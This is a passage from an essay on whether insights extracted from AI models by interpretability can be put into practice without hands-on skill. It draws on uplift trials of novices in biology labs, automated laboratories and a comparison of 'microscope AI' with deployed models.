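People can also extract knowledge from a model as working code. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) studies scGPT, a model trained on the activity of genes in individual cells. An automated search screened dozens of hypotheses about what the model had learned. One led to a small region of the network that arranges blood cells by how far they have developed, with stem cells at one end and mature cells on branches at the other. The paper turns this arrangement into a compact algorithm that others can run on their own data, and reports that it is competitive with existing methods.

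Someone with suitable data needs almost no practice to use such an algorithm, because a computer carries out every step. But the algorithm does not help them grow or handle the cells. Biologists already knew the order in which blood cells develop, which made the result easy to check but limited how much they could learn from it.

Other attempts have recovered less. When a single-cell foundation model processes one gene, its attention weights determine how much it draws on information about the others. Researchers hoped these weights would reveal which genes control which, but *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) found that they mainly reflected which genes tend to be active together, something ordinary statistics can already show.

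*From Observation to Insight* (2026) concludes from such mixed results that interpretability is about "the *model*, not the *world*". A model can predict well by relying on a coincidence in its data, and even a perfect account of how it works would then describe that coincidence, whereas a technique learned from a working laboratory has at least worked there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise recommends treating mechanisms found in models as hypotheses that need independent tests.

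### Extraction as codification

A model's weights are tacit in a somewhat different way from a human expert's knowledge. The weights are numbers that anyone with the file can copy, so they meet part of the definition of explicit knowledge, but nobody can read them as a description of anything. Someone who copies them gets the model's abilities without an explanation, as a laboratory does when it buys a PCR machine. Extracting an explanation is therefore a form of codification, and it requires resources of its own. In Prima Mente's case, Goodfire's scientists joined the company's team to do the work.

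Cowan and Foray's three stages of codification help explain why the Alzheimer's result was easier to express than the chess concepts. Goodfire had to find out what mattered, but biologists already had a term for fragment length, so writing the message was simple. Schut and colleagues had no words for what they had found. Human vocabulary may fit a model's concepts least well where the model is most capable. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent in the deeper layers. The deeper layers might represent better ideas that people have no names for, or the same ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

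Researchers can examine a network far more thoroughly than a person. They can record all its activity, repeat a case as often as they like and remove one part to see what changes. Nor does a network conceal knowledge from rivals, as a person might. Examining a network this closely can reveal what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge, as when Goodfire noticed that fragment length was important without having set out to look for it. But the methods limit what researchers find. Schut and colleagues, for example, looked only for concepts that a simple weighted sum could represent.

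What people extract from a model may also differ from what the model does. Goodfire built its 11-measurement formula as a simpler substitute for the way Pleiades makes its diagnosis, so that people could understand and test the formula. In this respect, it resembles the explanations that Turner says human experts compose for a particular audience.

### No source laboratory to visit

The Glasgow physicists could go to Moscow because someone there had already measured the crystals. People who extract an idea from a model may have no such laboratory to visit, depending partly on how the model learned.

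AlphaZero had practised the task that the grandmasters wanted to learn. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in its network, which was trained without any human games, so it must have learned them through its own play. AlphaZero can also demonstrate its skill in any new position, much as a source laboratory can demonstrate a technique, but it can't explain what it does.

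Pleiades learned from data that people produced by drawing blood and preparing samples, so it lacks any practical knowledge that left no trace in that data. For instance, a model trained only on the two cancer laboratories' written protocols could not have learned that stirring mattered. A model also trained on their results might have detected a difference between the laboratories, but its data would not have included the cause.

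This is only a small problem for a blood test, because many people know how to collect and sequence DNA, and Prima Mente runs its own laboratory. The problem is greater if a model suggests a material or process that nobody has made. Its first users would then be more like the Canadians who invented the TEA laser than the British laboratories that copied it. Like the physicists who learned from somebody who had never built a laser, they might get detailed answers to their questions and still fail. Once one group succeeded, others could learn from it in the usual way.

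The first group would also find failure harder to interpret. If nobody has done the work before, no expert can try it at the group's bench to check the equipment and materials, and the extracted claim might be wrong. Glasgow's physicists could not have known whether to blame the crystal, their own technique or the original claim if nobody had measured their poor crystal before.

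## Whether AI can teach or replace hands-on skill

A group with no expert to visit could ask a language model for help at the bench. Unlike a paper, a model can answer follow-up questions, and its training data includes more manuals than any technician could read, so it might supply a step that other sources leave out. Researchers measure this help with uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI assistance.

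### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind to use a real laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

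The participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them any techniques or told them which materials to use. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Three core tasks used a harmless virus to represent the main stages of making one. The table gives Active Site's published success rates.

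| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, the study's main measure. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

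The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it (P = 0.059). The P value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would have given weaker evidence.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. In simplified form,

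log(p / (1 − p)) = ease of the task + ability of the participant + effect of AI on that task

where p is the chance that a participant completes a task. The analysis assumes that AI has broadly similar effects on different tasks, so the tasks that many people completed help to estimate its effect on the others. It suggests that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this sort about 1.4 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the interval includes both no effect and some harm.

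The AI group did get further into the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average, on a measure that accounts for people who never finished. This is a rare direct estimate of how much AI shortened practice time, though participants worked on several tasks at once and could choose which to do first.

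More than half of the beginners in the group without AI managed to grow cells in eight weeks using only the internet. The researchers had expected this to be difficult, because people usually learn from a mentor how to keep their work sterile and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak warn biosecurity specialists against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for protection. The result supports their warning for growing cells, but the low success rates on the later tasks show that it doesn't apply equally to everything novices might attempt.

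Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach techniques like these better than text can, as one would expect of ostensive knowledge. Because both groups could watch videos, the trial measured what AI adds to them, not how well people would do with AI and no videos.

### What the trial could and could not detect

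The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence.

The result could also have depended on a few able people. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 3 per cent of the AI group and 2 per cent of the other group would have done both. The actual figures were at least 5.2 and 6.6 per cent, so the same people evidently tended to succeed at both tasks. One or two more such people in either group would have changed the comparison noticeably.

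Many participants may not have used the models well. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks people may be slow to learn how to get the best from AI. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it isn't clear that encouraging heavier use would have helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

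*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a joint analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had often given bad advice. The analysis was based on the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before any handwork, participants had to choose the right materials from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones.

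According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the handwork could be as high as 41 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the whole AI group. That figure is probably too high for the average participant, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The other 17 had a workable plan but still failed. Some may have lacked practice, and others may have run out of time or followed bad advice about a later step.

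This reanalysis matters because choosing materials requires explicit knowledge, so a trial that tests it together with handwork can overstate how much of an obstacle manual skill is. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, even if the models were no better at teaching manual skill.

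### Trials on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI in a study that involved no handwork. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

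The novices' relative gain from using AI looks impressive partly because they began so low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts their accuracy at 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were failing to get or accept some of the correct answers the models could give.

The difference between these two biology studies may reflect the length of the tasks as well as tacit knowledge. Both studies mostly used models from around the first half of 2025, but the computer problems usually asked for a single answer, while success in the laboratory required a long series of steps to go right. People can fail at long tasks even when no handwork is involved. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found generally no significant benefit from AI on complete tasks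 in computer security, and almost nobody finished the harder ones.

People may also leave out information the model needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models given written medical scenarios identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people without them. The study identifies the exchange between user and model as the problem. This looks like what Collins calls mismatched salience, because a patient may not know which symptom to mention and the model may not prompt the patient for it.

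Other laboratory results are more encouraging but harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that novices with AI succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate for novices without AI, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Success could also have led to heavier use, since people who get further have more to ask about.

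*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day biology exercise. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI completed it, compared with one of the five without. The groups were so small that, even if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in four.

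As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. New models can come out faster than such trials can be run. Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were at work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a newer model can help with computer work. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. Nobody knows how much of that gain would carry over to a laboratory, where people also have to wait for cells to grow.

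### Learning from recorded conversations

The best evidence that AI can pass on experienced workers' habits comes from an office. In *Generative AI at Work*, first circulated in 2023, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 people who answered customers' questions by text chat for a software company. The company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats, which they could use, edit or ignore. The assistant's developers had trained it on past conversations, using data on how each one turned out and whether the worker was a top performer.

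Workers with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled workers resolved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced and skilled gained very little. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as unassisted workers with more than six months' experience, so the assistant cut their practice time, P, by at least four months.

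One would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on the habits of skilled workers, who already had them. The economists also found that less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones. During outages, workers who had been using the assistant still performed better than they had before it arrived, so they had apparently learned from it. Part of the gain could have simpler causes, such as not having to type every reply or look up technical documents.

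The company did not have to ask its best workers to explain their skill, and they may not have known which of their phrases calmed an angry customer. The developers didn't need to know either, because the model could learn from training which replies were associated with good results.

Customer support by chat is an unusually favourable case for this method. Workers deal with customers entirely in text, so a transcript leaves out little that affected the customer. Thousands of people do similar work, and the company knows how each conversation ended. A new worker can also use a suggested reply immediately, whereas someone given good advice about handling a crystal still has to carry it out by hand.

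Laboratory records are much less complete. Protocols can omit an important step, as those of the two American cancer laboratories did, and published results leave out most failures. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test based on raw data from 100 routine tasks, because images and charts selected for papers may not show how ambiguous everyday results are. To repeat the customer-support result in laboratories, a company would first have to record a lot of ordinary work, including work that went wrong.

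### An assistant that watches the work

A camera can record some of this work and let a model comment on it as it happens. The model could point out a mistake that a beginner hasn't noticed, whereas a beginner using a text assistant has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it.

Models have become good at judging single pictures. AISI tested them on photographs of problems that novices meet in the laboratory, such as contaminated samples and unfamiliar instrument readings. In mid-2025 it found for the first time that models gave better answers than experts. But in these tests somebody had already chosen the photograph and asked a question about it, whereas an assistant watching a whole session has to pick out the few seconds that matter.

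While preparing their pilot study, the Los Alamos researchers tried an assistant that could take in live video and speech. *Press the Red Button, Dave* reports that participants found it distracting and that it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers went back to a text-based model for the study itself. An expert would have ignored the advice, but a novice cannot tell whether the button is missing or just hard to find.

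Later systems have used recordings of skilled work to guide the model. In *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing laboratory practice* (2025), Patricia Skowronek, Anant Nawalgaria and Matthias Mann describe an assistant for laboratories that analyse proteins. It turns a video of an experienced researcher into written instructions, and it checks other people's recordings against written instructions to find mistakes. It caught common errors but had trouble with specialist equipment and the exact positions of objects. The study did not test whether novices learned faster with the assistant.

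A camera should help most with relational tacit knowledge. It reduces mismatched salience, because the learner no longer has to know what to ask. It can convey ostensive knowledge by showing the right movement next to the learner's own. It could also help uncover unrecognised knowledge. Recordings from the two cancer laboratories would have shown one stirring its samples and the other rocking them, although somebody would still have had to work out that this difference, out of many, affected the cells.

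Somatic skill remains with the person doing the work. A camera can't show how tightly a clamp is gripping a thread, and a learner who sees the correct movement still has to practise it. Prompt correction from the assistant may shorten that practice. The people who build the assistant also need more skill than before. They have to decide which mistakes matter, find experts to record, and update the recordings when a laboratory changes its equipment. If they overlook a mistake that experts avoid without thinking, the assistant probably won't detect it either.

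### Automated laboratories

Robots can perform the movements so that no person has to learn them. This extends black-boxing beyond machines that perform one procedure, such as copying DNA, because an AI model could direct a laboratory full of instruments and change the procedure after each result. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed tens of thousands of reactions for an automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 per cent. People still prepared the reagents and loaded them into the machines.

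Models also reduce the skill needed to set up such a system. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers can say what they want in ordinary language and have a model write the code to operate their instruments. They then need to learn less programming, which is mostly explicit knowledge. So far, the approach has mainly worked on relatively simple devices.

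A robot that takes over a manual task still needs physical skill, so engineers have to work out how firmly it should grip a tube, how it can tell that the tube is in place and what it should do when the tube isn't. *LabEvolver* (2026) presents a robotic system that stores lessons from its own attempts and uses them in later ones, so it does some of the practising itself. But it depends on basic skills and safety rules designed by people, and its developers acknowledge that these may limit how it handles unfamiliar operations and new kinds of failure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that language models make automated laboratories more flexible but don't remove the need for the engineering behind them.

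Users of an automated laboratory need less hands-on skill, but the people who build and maintain it have more to learn. They may acquire a feel for which valve tends to stick or which error message they can safely ignore, and never write it down. This concentrates tacit knowledge in a smaller group. Automation can still save a lot of time overall, because engineers can copy a robot's program to another machine of the same type in minutes, whereas every human technician has to practise separately. The robot can also log its movements, which makes it less likely that two laboratories will unknowingly stir their samples in different ways.

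Recognising a good result is harder to automate than the physical work of producing it. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Other chemists objected that its software had misread the X-ray measurements used to identify the products, and that many of the materials were already known. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that the A-Lab researchers published a correction in January 2026, revising their claims about how many of the materials were new and how many syntheses had succeeded. The robots had done the physical work, but the disputed step was a judgement that crystallographers learn to make by examining a lot of measurements.

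Models are also still poor at deciding what to try next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked for the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 per cent of the criteria. Agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but hadn't applied it. The test may be somewhat unfair, because it scores agents against what the laboratory decided, and another choice might have worked just as well.

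Even a laboratory that made every decision correctly would have to wait for its experiments. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed answer immediately and at almost no cost. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Robots can work through the night and run many tests in parallel, but they can't much shorten a series in which each test depends on the result of the last.

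Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that these delays may help explain why a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

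## The argument that extracted insight would still wait for practice

An idea that researchers extracted from a trained model would have to wait its turn for laboratory testing like any other idea. There is a five-step argument that people would face a further delay even after they understood the idea.

1. Using a new scientific insight usually takes skill that the insight does not contain.
2. Reading a model's internals gives people explicit statements, not that skill.
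3. People gain the skill mainly by trial, at a pace that depends on people and materials.
4. A delay therefore remains after people have understood the insight.
5. The delay is long enough to affect whether microscope AI can compete with deployed AI.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Studies of laboratories and factories support the claims about skill and trial. The claim about reading a model's internals is an inference from the first few attempts to do it. The claim about competition is a less secure inference, because no developer has relied on microscope AI while a rival deployed a similar model.

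### When people already have the skill

The evidence that understanding is not enough comes mainly from studies of newcomers. Collins found nobody who had built a TEA laser from papers alone. For two years, the Chinese steel plants that had Soviet equipment but no training produced no more than plants with old equipment. People who already practise a related technique may need much less time.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was in that position when he looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), he chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist, the company's AI system for proposing and ranking hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist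 chooses better. But Peltz could test all five in much the same way, so acting on the system's ideas probably took no new skill. If researchers had read the names of those two drugs out of a model's internals, the practice time, P, would have been just as short.

The advantage disappears when an insight requires work its users don't normally do. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) points out that experimenters have to judge whether an instrument is behaving normally, whether a specimen is representative and whether an odd reading deserves attention. He argues that nobody can cleanly separate this judgement from doing the experiment, and that scientists acquire it through repeated contact with instruments, failed runs and imperfect data. A group that has this experience with one kind of instrument may lack it with another.

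Mathematics and software need little practice of this kind. One of DeBardeleben's examples is the search for large networks in which each point has a limited number of links and no two points are more than a certain number of steps apart. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 combinations of these limits. Its log shows 192 new records between January and 7 October 2026, spread across 80 of the combinations. As DeBardeleben acknowledges, the log is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. But it shows how fast results can accumulate when a computer can check each one immediately. Anyone who downloads a new network can use it the same day.

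Understanding can take a long time in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind had already predicted "proof indigestion" as AI systems produce results faster than people can review them. An insight extracted from a model might therefore have a long U, the understanding time, and almost no P in mathematics, and the reverse in a foundry.

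### What a written finding can carry

The claim that extraction passes on no skill is too strong, because people can already get more than statements out of a model. Four grandmasters solved more chess puzzles after studying AlphaZero's examples, although nobody had put the ideas into words. The blood-cell algorithm taken from scGPT runs on a computer, and using it requires no laboratory skill.

Even a plain statement could shorten practice if it identified the variables that matter. The British laboratory that tried to machine its laser electrodes exactly might have saved months of work by learning that a rough shape would do. A model trained on results from many lasers might have overcome the mismatched salience by revealing this without either laboratory having to ask the right question. This is speculation, since nobody has yet extracted such a finding and measured how much practice it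 saved. The model could also have revealed this only if its training data recorded the electrodes' shape.

Records of practical work are often thin. Google DeepMind describes current models as having plenty of explicit scientific knowledge but lacking the craft a scientist uses to coax cells into growing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar point about companies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. They write that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down", a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. If they are right, no interpretability tool could extract this knowledge from a model trained on documents.

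Some craft is easy to write down once people have a reason to. Users of AI agents now write "skills", often short text files with instructions for a task. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, told Google DeepMind that she had put parts of her research process into such files. She works on a computer, though, so this is weak evidence about skill at the lab bench.

A more defensible claim is that extraction can pass on whatever a model has learned that people can record, including examples and code, but not somatic skill or the collective knowledge of a working laboratory. People would still need some practice for most new physical work.

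### How far people can speed up the trials

The most ambitious reply to the claim that trials limit how quickly insight becomes practice comes from *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lists several ways to avoid relying on a slow test. Someone who thinks harder may realise that earlier observations already contain the answer, or may find a faster test that is about as reliable. Many quick, unreliable tests run at once can sometimes replace a slow one. An experimenter can also combine several tests and spend more effort untangling the results.

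These methods could save a lot of time, but some of them need exceptionally good thinking, and the supplement is about an AI that would do that thinking. People using a microscope would have to do it themselves, apart from whatever insight they had already extracted. Running trials in parallel is the easiest method for them to adopt, since it mainly takes more benches and staff.

DeBardeleben also expects cheap reasoning to make experiments more productive, because simulations can rule out many candidates first. But he points out that a model can't use a measurement nobody has made. In his hypothetical example, AI agents searching for a material that survives extreme conditions propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, and the instruments have room for only two. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more modestly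 that where physical experiments remain the slowest step, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with the competing hypotheses.

Automation helps most where specimens and procedures are standard. James Zou, who develops AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that existing automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments with animals are much harder. Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories but notes that cells still need time to grow, and concludes that laboratory work determines the pace of much of science.

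Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this in a survey of 637 British and American scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 per cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 per cent had a smaller one. Codreanu told Hall that 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

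The survey supports the claim that physical work limits the pace, but it isn't evidence that people lack skill, because a laboratory whose expert technicians are all busy will also build up a backlog. The scientists also came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and they reported their own impressions.

### How much time faster understanding would save

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, warn that speeding up some research tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Suppose a group needs 12 months to understand a result and then 17 months to master the practice, for a total of 29 months. (Both figures are arbitrary, and the 17 months come from Collins's made-up report of a first success.) If an explanation extracted from a model cuts the understanding time to one month, the total falls to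 18 months. The group understands the result 12 times as fast but finishes only about 1.6 times as fast (29/18).

People can sometimes start practising before they fully understand what they are doing. If *a* is the share of the understanding time that they can also use for practice, then

total time = (1 − a)U + P

as long as the practice takes longer than the overlap.

| Share of understanding time also used for practice | Total if understanding takes 12 months | Total if it takes 1 month | Speed-up |
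|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 months | 18 months | 1.6 |
| Half | 23 months | 17.5 months | 1.3 |
| All | 17 months | 17 months | 1.0 |

The more people can practise in advance, the less they gain from a quick explanation. With complete overlap, they gain nothing. The delay after understanding would then grow from 5 months to 16, but only because understanding came earlier. A long wait after an insight therefore doesn't always mean that the insight has delayed anyone.

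How much people can realistically practise before they have an insight depends on the insight. The Glasgow physicists could practise hanging crystals for years without knowing why their readings were low. Nobody can practise a process before learning that it exists, but a laboratory can train its staff in general techniques that many processes need.

Parallel trials have the opposite effect on the value of a quick explanation. Suppose that 5 of the 17 months go on personal training and on trials that have to follow one another, and that the other 12 go on a search that several benches can share. With *n* benches and no overlap between understanding and practice,

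P = 5 + 12/n

| Benches | Practice time | Total if understanding takes 12 months | Total if it takes 1 month | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 29 months | 18 months | 1.6 |
| 2 | 11 months | 23 months | 12 months | 1.9 |
| 4 | 8 months | 20 months | 9 months | 2.2 |
| 12 | 6 months | 18 months | 7 months | 2.6 |

As practice gets shorter, understanding takes up a larger share of the total time, so shortening that step matters more. The formula overstates the benefit of parallel work, because a group that runs 12 trials at once can't use the result of one to choose the next. It also assumes that the group can find and pay for 12 teams.

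An insight into which variables matter would help more than a quick explanation alone. If it halved the 12-month search, one bench would finish in 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 months, the same time two benches would take without it.

Cutting the understanding time to a month may be optimistic, because U includes finding out whether the insight is true. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance. Before publishing the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations in two days and ranked the correct one first. This would probably have saved the team years, as Google DeepMind writes, but Penadés recognised the correct explanation only because his laboratory had already done the experiments, and another team would have had to test the explanations.

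### The same delay for a deployed rival

The delay puts microscope AI at a disadvantage only if a deployed rival can avoid some of it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside the systems. A deployed model also has to wait for furnaces, cell cultures, suppliers and permits. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of training, with Waymo's driverless cars, whose development goes back 20 years. Each stage of the cars' development needed slow trials on real roads, even though no person had to learn to drive them.

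If two developers have equally good models and start at the same time, the one that relies on a microscope falls behind by

extra delay = U + P (people with a written finding) − P (deployed model)

where U now includes the time it takes to extract the insight. The formula follows from the earlier steps of the argument and is not a published estimate. The next table applies it to the same example with one bench, using invented practice times for the deployed model.

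| How the rival gets the work done | Rival's practice time | Extra delay if U is 1 month | Extra delay if U is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do it with little help from the model | 17 months | 1 month | 12 months |
| People do it while the model troubleshoots | 12 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| The model directs robots | 6 months | 12 months | 23 months |

In the first row, the 17 months of practice do not affect the competition, because both sides need them. A long practice delay is therefore not enough to support the last step of the argument. The argument's supporters also have to show that a deployed model would get through the practice much faster than people working from a written finding.

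One reason extracted insight might still wait for practice is troubleshooting. A deployed model can examine a failed run and suggest what to change. In the strict version of microscope AI, people have only a written finding, and if it leaves something out, they have to work out the answer themselves or study the model again. The engineers in von Hippel and Tyre's study moved between factory and laboratory about twice per problem, and as many as seven times. If studying the model again took a month each time, the same number of returns would add about two months per problem, and as many as seven.

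Evidence on AI tutors doesn't apply to strict microscope AI for the same reason. AI helped beginners grow cells sooner and new customer-support workers improve faster, but in both cases a model was responding to people while they worked. If similar results hold for harder physical work, they would make microscope AI's extra delay longer, because only the rival gets the help. A cautious developer could give its staff some of the benefit of a tutor by letting them consult an older model it already trusted, but that model would have only the written account of the new finding.

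Writers disagree widely about how fast a deployed system could get physical work done. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could increase physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, before robots take over most of the work. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* presents an estimate that physical output in a fully automated economy would double about once a year. That forecast depends on the necessary machinery being fairly easy to build. The history of moving know-how between factories gives some reason to doubt that it would be.

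The developer with the deployed model could gain a further advantage by copying it after its first success. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Second Thoughts quotes, imagines Google making a million copies of AI equivalents of its best engineers, with their "tacit knowledge intact". Even if both developers took equally long to open their first site, the one with the model might open the next ten much sooner if it had suitable robots or workers there, because its rival would have to train technicians at each.

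Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. One of their reasons is that new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, and societies probably won't let developers scale these up quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the objection that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They accept that trials are the bottleneck but say researchers should then ask how to make drug testing faster.

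Microscope AI looks more competitive if slow institutions hold everyone back, because a rival's drug has to go through the same trials. If AI can soon direct workers or robots much more effectively than people can by themselves, the lower rows of the table are more realistic. The cautious developer would then need a lead of many months, which may be hard to keep if new frontier models come out as often as they did during Active Site's trial.

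Faster laboratories don't necessarily help the microscope either. If automation shortens practice equally for both developers, the extra delay stays the same. If the automation needs a capable model to run it, it mainly benefits the developer that deploys one. People could still run robots with ordinary software, so some of the benefit would be available to both developers.

In software, neither side needs much practice, so nearly all of the extra delay would be U. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. A company that lets agents do much of the work on its next model doesn't have to wait for people to understand every step, whereas a company using microscope AI does. Tacit knowledge is therefore probably a minor obstacle for microscope AI in AI research. The time people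 need to understand each finding would hold it back more.
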